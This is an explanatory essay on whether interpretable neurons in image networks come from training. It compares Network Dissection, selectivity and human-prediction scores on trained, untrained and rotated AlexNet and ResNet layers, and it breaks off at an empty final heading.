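# Are interpretable neurons a product of training? Trained and randomly initialized networks compared

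## What it means for a neuron to be interpretable, and what a random network is

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic procedure whose constants come from data. Its smallest working part is the neuron, or unit, which takes in many numbers and puts out one, its activation. Researchers call a unit interpretable when they can describe in ordinary words which inputs make its activation high. The usual example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that responds to table lamps in a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into places such as kitchens and coasts. The training labels named only places. One possible explanation is that training built a lamp detector because lamps help to tell a living room from a coast.

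That may well be true of the lamp unit, but the match with lamps doesn't prove it, because a unit can look selective without any learning. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and, without training it, found units that respond more strongly to faces than to other pictures.

### Units, training and random weights

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and, in most of the image networks discussed here, replaces a negative total with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the previous one as its input. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe one such network, AlexNet, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. It begins with five convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights, called a filter, slides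 across the image and repeats the same calculation at each position. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. The output of one filter is a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the local patch matches the filter. Three fully connected layers follow, whose units take input from the whole previous layer, and the last has one unit for each category the network can assign to an image.

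Most studies treat a filter's whole map, also called a channel, as one unit, so AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5) has 256 units. Baek and colleagues instead count every position on every map as a unit, which gives the same layer 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. Counts of selective units are therefore not comparable between the two conventions.

Training sets the weights in many small steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a program measures the error in its answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Bau and colleagues trained their standard AlexNet for 300,000 steps with 256 images each, or about 77 million image presentations.

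A network's weights need values before the first training step, and these usually come from a random number generator. This is called random initialization. Baek and colleagues drew each weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scaled to control the strength of the signal from layer to layer. A network left in this state is an untrained, or random, network. Researchers can also make a random network by overwriting the weights of a trained one with random values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used both methods on language models. When they overwrote trained weights, they gave the random weights the same mean and variance as the ones they replaced. Networks made in these two ways can differ considerably in the size of their weights, so the term "random network" means little unless one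 knows how the researchers randomized the weights.

The weights of a randomly initialized network are fixed once drawn, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. Each untrained unit therefore computes a definite function of the image, using the same architecture as a trained unit, and some photographs activate it more than others. Because photographs have regular structure, the ones that activate it most may well share a colour or a coarse layout, which a person looking at them will see as a theme.

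### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to score how well a unit matches a concept without a person having to look at every unit. It uses an image collection called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), which they merged from five existing collections. Annotations for objects, parts, materials and colours mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, while those for textures and scenes cover the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the same work, put the total at 1,197 concepts.

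The procedure for a unit k and a concept c runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold T that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotation and mark every pixel where the value reaches T. The marked region is the unit's mask, M.
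4. Compare the mask with the region L that the annotators labelled as concept c, using intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels in both regions, divided by the number in at least one of them.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Repeat for all the concepts. If the IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector, and keep the concept with the highest score as its label.

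The sums include only images x with at least one label in the same category as c. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units that detect lamps add one to the count. They call this count the number of unique detectors.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low in the sense that a unit can pass even when most of what it marks is something else. Suppose that a unit marks 1,000 pixels, that lamps occupy 1,500, and that the two regions share 100. The union is then 2,400 pixels and the IoU is just under 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector although nine tenths of the pixels it marks are not lamp. The examples that Bau and colleagues display on their project page have higher IoUs, between 0.058 and 0.293. They report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.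 This supports comparisons between networks, but it is less reassuring about any single unit near the cut-off.

In another sense, 0.04 is a demanding threshold. If the marked 0.5% of pixels were placed at random, the expected IoU would be at most about 0.005, however large the concept. A passing unit scores at least about eight times that, and random placement is unlikely to explain such a score for a concept with many labelled images. But this doesn't rule out a match by a unit with random weights, because its mask follows the colours and edges of the image, as any other unit's does. Trained or not, every unit has a top 0.5% and is compared with 1,197 concepts, which gives it many chances to match one.

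The method can also miss interpretable units because its vocabulary is limited. A unit that responds to something people would recognize at once gets a low score if Broden has no label for it.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgment, using AlexNet trained on places, and describe the method in their longer paper. Raters had earlier written short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters confirmed or rejected these phrases. Units with a confirmed phrase counted as interpretable, and 194 of the 256 units in conv5 did. Raters then saw fifteen images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted, together with a phrase, and voted on whether it described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it. In conv5 they judged 71% of the Network Dissection labels descriptive, against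 91% of the human ones. For Network Dissection's object labels the figure was 75%, and for its texture labels 39%. In the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words, raters judged 37% of the program's labels descriptive, against 82% of the human ones.

So the labels in late layers are decent, though clearly worse than a person's. The 71% leaves out the 62 conv5 units that people could not describe. All the units also came from a trained network, so the check doesn't show how raters would judge a label on an untrained one.

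### Other ways to score a unit

Overlap with labelled regions requires labelled regions. A cheaper option uses only the category of each image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here the first mean is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and the second is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for its best class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit has no preference, and a score of 1 means it is active for only one class.

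Baek and colleagues used the rank-sum test to pick out their face units. The test ranks a unit's responses to faces and non-faces together and gives the probability that chance alone would separate the two groups so well. They accepted units for which this probability was below 0.001. The test can show that a difference is consistent, but not that it is large. Baek and colleagues tested 43,264 units without correcting for the number of tests, so about 43 would be expected to pass by chance, but they found several times that many.

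These measures can disagree about the same unit. Gale and colleagues compared several of them on AlexNet units, using 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly. One popular measure, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had found a lamp unit in conv5 with a precision of 0.84. But 60 images are less than 0.01% of Gale and colleagues' set, and a unit can have high precision for lamps while failing to respond to most lamps and responding to many other things. Gale and colleagues found such misses and false alarms in the most selective units, and concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. Their conclusion is harsh partly because their classes are so narrow that a unit that responded to every dog would fail as a detector of any one breed.

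Interpretability can also be measured without concepts, by testing whether people can predict a unit's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. The share of correct answers is the unit's human-prediction score, and guessing gives 0.5. Thirty people judged each unit, and the study covered 767 units in nine networks. In the standard version, the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that people understood what activates the unit most strongly but little about its behaviour at lower activations.

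The human-prediction score requires no vocabulary, so it doesn't show what people based their predictions on. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) makes this easier to see by replacing the human with a program that chooses the new image most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating images. The program was run with three measures of similarity: average colour, a perceptual similarity measure, and membership of the same object class. A unit that responds to anything orange could score very well on average colour without detecting any kind of object.

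Researchers use language models to judge how interpretable the neurons in other language models are. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and asked for a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The auto-interpretability score measures how well the simulated activations agree with the real ones. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

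Simulation takes a lot of computation, so later work often uses simpler tasks. In detection, as Heap and colleagues describe it, the judging model is given the explanation and picks out the texts that activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the neuron. Researchers now apply these scores mostly to sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary.

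### Three questions about one unit

All these scores help assess whether a unit responds selectively to something people can recognize. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether training produced that selectivity or whether the network uses it.

Testing whether training makes neurons interpretable requires running the same measurement on an untrained network. Interpretability researchers learned this only after saliency maps had misled them. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount how an earlier team re-randomized all the weights of the networks under study and got nearly the same maps from many of the methods. The maps had looked convincing because they traced edges, which look meaningful to people whatever the network has learned. A unit's score could mislead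 in a similar way. If untrained units score as high as trained ones, the score alone is not evidence of learning, although a given trained unit may still have learned what its label says.

Every score above describes what activates a unit, but not how the rest of the network uses that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The network might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and the explanation "active on full stops" fits both. Researchers usually investigate how a unit is used by removing it. Morcos and colleagues did this by holding a unit's activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network performed. They found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop in performance.

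Whether training created a unit's selectivity is also a separate question from whether the network uses it. Random weights may happen to give a unit a mild preference for round shapes, and later layers may learn to rely on it. Or training may produce a good lamp detector alongside several other units that carry the same information, so that removing the detector barely reduces the network's performance.

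## Network Dissection applied to an untrained AlexNet

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they scored in 2017. They list it as "random" and don't describe how they drew the weights. For comparison, they scored AlexNets trained on labelled photographs. One was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, most of them objects. Others were trained on the scene collections Places205 and Places365, and one on ImageNet and Places365 combined.

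They also scored ten networks of the same or a closely related design that had learned without human labels. In this self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. One network learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and another to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. Others learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images or to put video frames in order.

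### How many concepts the untrained network matches

Bau and colleagues show the untrained network's result only in plots. Two bar charts show its number of unique detectors in conv5, with coloured segments for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A third plot shows its number of unique object detectors against its accuracy at recognizing human actions. Bau and colleagues print no counts for the untrained network and don't discuss it in the text, so readers can only estimate the total and the number in each category from the plots.

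The order of the bars gives some help. In the chart that compares architectures, the bars seem to run from tallest to shortest, because networks of the same design don't always stand together. The untrained AlexNet comes last, just after the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It also comes last in the chart that includes the self-supervised networks. The authors' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, released a separate report on many of these networks, and the title of each report gives the counts for one layer. Four of them cover conv5:

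- AlexNet trained on Places205: MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*
- the network trained to predict sound: MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*
- a network called "moving", which learned from camera movement: MIT CSAIL's *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*
- a network called "egomotion", trained to predict the camera's own motion: MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*

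The three self-supervised networks appear in the chart in this order, so its bars also seem to run from tallest to shortest. If they do, the untrained network, which comes last, has at most 13 unique detectors, about a fifth of the 61 in the Places205 network. This is an estimate, since the untrained network may be last only because it belongs to neither group.

The charts also show only one untrained network. Bau and colleagues retrained the Places205 network from three new random starts and got similar counts each time, but they report no repeats for the untrained network.

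Even with these reservations, training on labelled photographs clearly adds many concepts, but not all training does. The egomotion network was trained but matches only 13 concepts. The self-supervised networks have many texture detectors and few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts their training task requires. One of their examples is the colouring network, which has almost no colour detectors. This example is weak evidence about training, because the network receives grey images and its units cannot respond to colour as such, whatever the task. An untrained copy given grey images would have the same gap.

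### What luck alone gives

Perhaps untrained units pass the test by luck. Suppose that a unit marks a fraction q of all pixels, that a concept covers a fraction p, and that the two are independent. They then share a fraction qp of the pixels and together cover q + p − qp, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{qp}{q + p - qp}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{p} - 1.$$

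Since p cannot exceed 1, the IoU cannot exceed q, which is 0.005 here, an eighth of the cut-off.

The small size of the mask also limits units that match a concept well. If a mask covering a fraction q of the pixels lies entirely inside a concept covering a fraction p, the IoU is q/p. For q = 0.005, this falls to the threshold of 0.04 when p reaches 0.125, so the unit cannot be a detector of anything that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, however well it has learned the concept. If the concept instead lies entirely inside the mask, the IoU is p/q, so the concept has to cover more than 0.02% of the pixels. The table shows these calculations for q = 0.005.

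| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU from luck | Highest possible IoU | Share of marked pixels that must show the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.0049 | 0.017 | impossible |

In every row where passing is possible, the concept has to appear in the mask at least eight times as often as it would by chance.

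These are averages, and actual overlaps vary around them, which matters most for rare concepts. Broden, the labelled image collection, includes any concept with at least ten images, and the average scene label has only 38. Marked pixels also come in patches, so a mask could cover several images of a rare scene by accident. The program then keeps the best match out of 1,197 concepts, which favours chance matches.

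A rough calculation suggests that chance would still produce very few scene detectors. It assumes 468 scene labels with 38 images each, or about 17,800 images, and a unit that marks 89 whole images at random. To count as a detector for a given scene, the unit must mark at least five of that scene's 38 images, which has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. A layer of 256 units has about 120,000 unit-scene pairs, so the expected number of accidental scene detectors is around 0.16 per layer.

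Chance matches are more likely for textures. The program compares a unit with a texture only on images that have a texture label, but it sets the unit's activation threshold using all the images. At most about 6,600 of the 63,305 images that Bau and colleagues count in Broden have a texture label. A unit that responds most strongly to busy patterns may therefore mark 2% of the area of the texture images instead of 0.5%, or nearly 5% if all its strongest activations fall there. The same calculation then gives one or two accidental texture detectors among 256 units. That is a small share of the total for a network with 61 unique detectors, but it could be a noticeable share for an untrained network.

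### What random filters respond to

If luck explains only a detector or two, the others in an untrained network must come from regularities in the images. A first-layer filter in AlexNet has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, one for each pixel and colour channel. Random weights don't cancel out exactly, so one filter may have more weight on red than on green and respond more to red patches. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so patches differ mostly in their overall brightness and colour, and these differences dominate a random filter's response. Later layers add up many of these responses over larger areas, so their units can respond to colour and coarse texture without any training.

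Some of these units will get labels that sound more sophisticated than what the units compute. This already happens in first layers, where filters see too little of the image to recognize objects. In the released results, MIT CSAIL's report on one such layer, *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists six units that match colours, six that match textures, and one that matches sky. A filter 11 pixels wide can respond to blue but can't recognize sky. In the first layer of the ImageNet network, Bau and colleagues show a similar unit that the program labels "sky" and people described as "blue". In the Places network, the program labels a first-layer unit "veined", a texture, while people described it as "green".

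The released results also cover an AlexNet that had barely begun training. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports results for its fourth convolutional layer, conv4. At least 18 of the 166 units are labeled "grass" with an IoU of 0.10 or more, and the best reach 0.14. These scores are too high to be due to chance. Grass is usually green and finely textured, and a nearly random unit may well respond to both properties. However, the weights were no longer strictly random, so the first training steps may have contributed.

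These scores are as high as those of some units presented as successes of training. In a talk about the same work, Bau and colleagues showed units from a fully trained Places365 network that scored 0.13 for cars and 0.15 for roads. An IoU of 0.14 alone is therefore not enough to show learning. It is stronger evidence for cars, which come in many colours, than for grass or sky, which a simple response to colour may pick out. The obvious check is to compare a trained unit with the best untrained unit for the same concept.

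The comparison between the barely trained network and a trained one depends on whether one counts all detectors or only unique ones. In the barely trained network, 43% of conv4 units pass as detectors, compared with 39% of conv5 units in the network trained on labelled scenes from Places205. These are different layers, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that training makes more units interpretable. However, the barely trained network has only 20 unique detectors, compared with 61 in the Places205 network, because many of its units detect the same few simple concepts. The two counts can also rank trained networks differently. The moving network has more detectors than the sound network (60 against 48) but fewer unique ones (16 against 21).

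### How the activation threshold affects labels

The labels also depend on the fraction of activations marked, q, which is set at the top 0.5%. With a cut-off of 0.04, a concept can get a detector only if it covers between 0.04q and 25q of the pixels. If q were lowered to 0.001, no concept that covers more than 2.5% of the pixels could pass. Raising q to 0.05 would mean that an unrelated unit reaches the cut-off by chance for any concept covering more than a sixth of the pixels.

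This limit hides part of what random filters respond to. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and even a perfect detector of a colour that common scores only 0.055. A unit that responds solely to a more common colour may not count as a detector. In the first-layer report, red units reach 0.11, while the best unit labelled "white" reaches 0.03. Network Dissection therefore probably undercounts colour selectivity in both untrained and trained networks.

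Moving the threshold can also change a unit's label, even though the network stays the same. Suppose lamps cover 0.4% of the pixels and ceilings 4%, and a unit responds most strongly to lamps and more weakly to ceilings. At q = 0.5%, half of its mask might lie on lamps and half on ceilings. The IoU is then 0.38 for lamps and 0.06 for ceilings, so the unit is labeled a lamp detector. At q = 5%, the mask might cover all the lamps and three quarters of the ceilings. The IoU is then 0.08 for lamps and 0.50 for ceilings, so the unit is labeled a ceiling detector.

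Bau and colleagues tested whether changing the IoU cut-off altered their ranking of networks, but they report no such test for the activation threshold. The threshold also makes misses unavoidable, because a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels can include at most a tenth of a concept that covers 5%. Gale and colleagues criticized supposed object detectors for their poor hit rates, and a label from Network Dissection does not guarantee a good hit rate.

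### Rotating a trained layer

Trained and untrained networks differ in almost everything they compute. Bau and colleagues also ran a comparison that keeps the information the same and changes only how it is distributed among the units.

At each image position, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of this space with a random matrix Q, so that each new unit became a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. For example, rotating the axes for two units, a and b, by 45 degrees gives the new units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a responds to lamps and b to grass, the first new unit responds to both, and its label becomes less clear. The reverse rotation recovers a and b exactly, so no information is lost.

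Bau and colleagues used the rotation to decide between two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in this space match some concept, and single units look interpretable only because they are directions like any other. This was their default assumption, because earlier researchers had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If it is correct, a rotation would change which concepts the layer matches but not how many. The second hypothesis is that matches are unusual and that learning aligns concepts with single units.

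Rotating the axes of conv5 reduced the number of unique detectors by 80% in the network trained on Places205. An 80% reduction from the 61 concepts in the released report leaves about twelve, close to the estimated maximum for the untrained network. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found that the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The count dropped in both, and it dropped more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors before rotation.

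Some units still match concepts after mixing. MIT CSAIL's released report for a fully rotated conv4 lists *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Many of these units match a grid texture, with IoUs up to 0.17, but one matches cars at 0.05 and another matches wheels at 0.04. Zhou and colleagues found that a mixture of units may look like a convincing head detector when one sees only the images that activate it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than a single unit's.

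In principle, a rotated layer is just as useful to the rest of the network, since the next layer's weights could undo the rotation. Zhou and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, with an accuracy of 50.3%, and froze its convolutional layers. They then gave the three fully connected layers new random weights and retrained them, once on the original output of the frozen layers and once on a rotated version. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original output and 51.7% with the rotated one. The drop in unique detectors therefore came with almost no loss of accuracy, so a network can be good at its task without many units that people can label.

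Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a layer needs training to reach a given score, but not whether concepts line up with single units better than with arbitrary mixtures of units. Rotating the trained layer tests this second question because it keeps the learned information. If training had spread concepts such as lamps, beds and cars evenly over all directions, a trained layer would match more concepts than an untrained one but lose nothing when rotated. The large loss in AlexNet shows that this didn't happen. It doesn't show that a single unit is the best possible detector of its concept, because Bau and colleagues tried only random mixtures, and a well-chosen combination of units might do better.

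The 80% drop also doesn't prove that training alone aligned the concepts with the units. In an untrained layer with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, no axis is special at first, because rotating the weights doesn't change their distribution. But the network then replaces each unit's negative totals with zero, which treats the units separately and might make single units easier to label than mixtures even without training. Rotating an untrained layer would show how much of the drop comes from this step, but Bau and colleagues rotated only trained layers.

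## How unit scores change as a network trains

Researchers track how unit scores change between initialization and the end of training by saving copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and scoring the units in each one. Bau and colleagues did this for conv5 of an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes in Places205, and Zhou and colleagues extended this record in their longer paper.

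### AlexNet from its first training steps

The standard training run for this network is 300,000 iterations (training steps). Bau and colleagues followed it to 2.4 million iterations, and Zhou and colleagues to 3 million. Each iteration uses 256 images and Places205 contains 2.4 million images, so one epoch, a complete pass through the training images, takes about 9,400 iterations.

| Iteration | Images processed | Epochs | Event |
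|---|---|---|---|
| 2,446 | 0.63 million | 0.26 | One unit already matches snowy mountains |
| about 10,000 | 2.6 million | 1.1 | Object and part detectors begin to appear |
| 300,000 | 77 million | 32 | Standard training ends |
| 2,400,000 | 614 million | 256 | Bau and colleagues' curve ends |
| 3,000,000 | 768 million | 320 | Zhou and colleagues' curve ends |

Object and part detectors therefore begin to appear after about one epoch, a thirtieth of the way through standard training. The published curves can make this look late. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017), a workshop paper on the same experiment, plots the detectors against training iterations on a logarithmic axis, where the first 10,000 iterations take up more than half the width.

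Their plot also shows validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on images kept out of training. They give no values along either curve, and the sentence in the workshop paper that should compare the two breaks off after a comma. Over the whole of training, though, both rise. Accuracy goes from about 0.5%, the rate for guessing among 205 scene categories, to about 50%, and the number of unique detectors goes from perhaps 13 or fewer in an untrained AlexNet to 61 in the Places205 network. This is weak evidence of a link between them, because almost everything about a network changes during training.

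Two variants of the same AlexNet suggest that accuracy is only loosely related to the detectors a network learns. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations within every batch to a common mean and spread, accuracy rose slightly to 50.5%, but the number of detectors dropped considerably. When they instead left out dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Their untested intuition about batch normalization is that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes easily during training, with much the same effect as the random rotations they applied to a finished layer.

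### From roads to cars

Zhou and colleagues also followed six conv5 units individually. Unit 138 matches snowy mountains as early as iteration 2,446. Units 74 and 108 match roads at first, but later unit 74 matches cars and unit 108 matches airplanes.

The early snowy-mountain match may have little to do with learning. The label appears to be one of Broden's scene labels, which cover whole images, and photographs of snowy mountains contain a lot of white and blue. A unit with a random preference for those colours would tend to score higher on this label even before training. The unit's score at iteration 0 would settle this, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

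A unit's label can change from road to car or airplane even when the unit has hardly changed, because the label is the concept with the highest IoU at that moment. Suppose a unit scores 0.060 for roads and 0.055 for cars. If the two scores swap, the label changes from road to car. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on tarmac, so a unit that marks the lower part of street scenes may shift gradually from roads to cars.

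Bau and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about whether such changes are typical. In their paper, they report no evidence that units move between categories of concept during training. They write that conv5 units don't become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeat this in the journal and workshop versions. But Bau and colleagues write on their project page that units change from detecting "low-level patterns or visually simple concepts" such as roads to detecting more complex concepts such as cars.

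The two claims are mostly compatible, because the papers' claim is about Broden's categories (colour, texture, material, part, object and scene) and the project page's is about visual complexity. Roads and cars are both objects, so a unit can go from a visually simple concept to a complex one without changing category, as units 74 and 108 did. The claims still conflict over "low-level patterns", because a unit that went from a texture to an object would have changed category. The papers give no example of this in a network trained from scratch.

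The lack of category changes reported in the papers also doesn't show that units responded to objects as such from the start. Broden's object category includes grass, which many units already matched in the barely trained AlexNet. If such a unit later learned to detect horses, Network Dissection would label it an object detector throughout.

### Repeated runs and fine-tuning

The three Places205 networks that Bau and colleagues retrained from new random weights all reached an accuracy of about 50.0%, and they had similar numbers of both total and unique detectors. The counts therefore depend mainly on the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and little on the initial weights.

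A given unit can learn different concepts in different runs. The project page shows a Places205 AlexNet in which conv5 unit 138 detects heads, whereas the unit 138 that Zhou and colleagues followed matched snowy mountains. The unit may have changed its concept later in training, but the two examples more likely come from different runs, and unit numbers don't correspond between runs.

The starting weights could still influence which concept each unit ends up with. Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a different dataset. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units (54%) kept their concept, and 135 (53%) did when they fine-tuned a Places365 network on ImageNet.

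These figures probably include units whose best match is too weak for them to count as detectors. In the Places205 network, only 99 of the 256 conv5 units pass the 0.04 cut-off, fewer than the number reported here to have kept their concept. Units with low scores switch labels easily, so the share that keep their concept may be higher among detectors.

The units that changed often moved to something that looks similar. One unit in the ImageNet network detected white dogs and came to detect waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in this network by what the old and new concepts had in common:

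- a similar shape: 47 units
- a similar texture: 31
- similar colours: 18
- a similar type of object: 13
- no clear similarity: 8

So 109 of the 117 units detected something that partly resembled what they had detected before. This is suggestive, but two concepts can resemble each other in shape, texture or colour, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the concepts of two randomly paired units would. If the pattern is real, a unit's chance preference under random weights may similarly influence what it comes to detect when a network trains from scratch. Testing this would require comparing each unit's response before training with the concept it detects afterwards.

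Some units change category during fine-tuning, unlike those in the network trained from scratch. One unit matched white, then a crystalline texture, and finally waterfalls. In the network fine-tuned on ImageNet, another unit changed from detecting hair to detecting dogs.

The new dataset also changes how many objects the layer matches. According to the workshop paper, an AlexNet fully trained on ImageNet has 49 object detectors covering 21 different objects, while one fully trained on Places365 has 81 covering 40. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet network on Places365, the number of different objects first fell and then kept rising. When they fine-tuned the Places365 network on ImageNet, the number fell slowly. Further training can therefore reduce the number of object detectors in a layer, even while the network improves at its new task.

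### The human-prediction task without humans

Network Dissection can score many checkpoints because it is fully automated. The human-prediction task, in which people guess which of two new images activates a unit more, was too expensive to use this way, since scoring 767 units had cost at least $12,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the people with a program that uses DreamSim, an image-similarity model tuned to agree with human judgments of which pictures look alike.

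The program receives what a person would: the strongly activating images (E⁺), the weakly activating ones (E⁻) and the two new images. For each new image q, it computes the average similarity s to each set and takes the difference:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit more and q⁻ the other one, the probability that the program chooses correctly is

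$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it turns a difference of zero into 0.5. The constant α sets how far a given difference moves p from 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues average p over 20 such tasks and call the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, and the bracket in the formula equals 0.3. Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, but this number presumably divides the bracket instead of multiplying it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a score above 0.66, and the paper includes scores of 0.99. Dividing gives p = 0.87 in this example.

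Zimmermann and colleagues chose α using 5% of the units that people had already scored and adjusted nothing else to fit the human data. Across all the scored units, the correlation between MIS and the human-prediction score was 0.80. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so the human scores are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

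They also tested MIS on units that nobody had scored. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people do the task. People did best on the units with high MIS and worst on those with low MIS, with randomly chosen units in between. This is good evidence that MIS can replace the human task, but MIS has the same limits as that task, including a focus on the images at the two extremes of a unit's range.

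Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the MIS of its units after each epoch. Each unit is the average of one channel over all positions. Even before training, the average MIS was above the chance level of 0.5, and the images that activate the untrained units most suggest that these units depend heavily on colour. This is to be expected of random filters, because averaging a channel over the whole image emphasizes the image's overall colour and brightness. The images that activate a unit most therefore tend to share a colour, which a program that compares appearances can use.

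After one epoch, the average unit score had risen to about 0.93. Most of the gain came from the later layers, and the early layers did not improve. The average then fell over the rest of training as accuracy rose. The early peak is higher than the average of any of the 835 finished models that Zimmermann and colleagues also scored. Those averages range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and the more accurate models tended to score lower.

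Accuracy and MIS both rise in the first epoch, but afterwards MIS falls while accuracy keeps rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network can improve fastest at first by learning simple features loosely related to the classes, such as the color blue for fish. In their explanation, people recognize these features easily, but more complex features that are harder to describe later replace them. To support this, they show the images that most and least activate some units whose MIS dropped sharply between the second epoch and the last.

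The explanation is plausible, and it fits the AlexNet record, in which object detectors only begin to appear after about one epoch. But Zimmermann and colleagues chose the example units because their scores had dropped, so we can't tell from them how common the replacement is. The falling curve also comes from a single network. Accuracy rises steadily during training, so anything that falls steadily over the same period will be strongly anticorrelated with it, whether or not the two are related. Training several networks of the same design to different accuracies would be a better test than following one network as it trains.

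### Class selectivity in the first epoch

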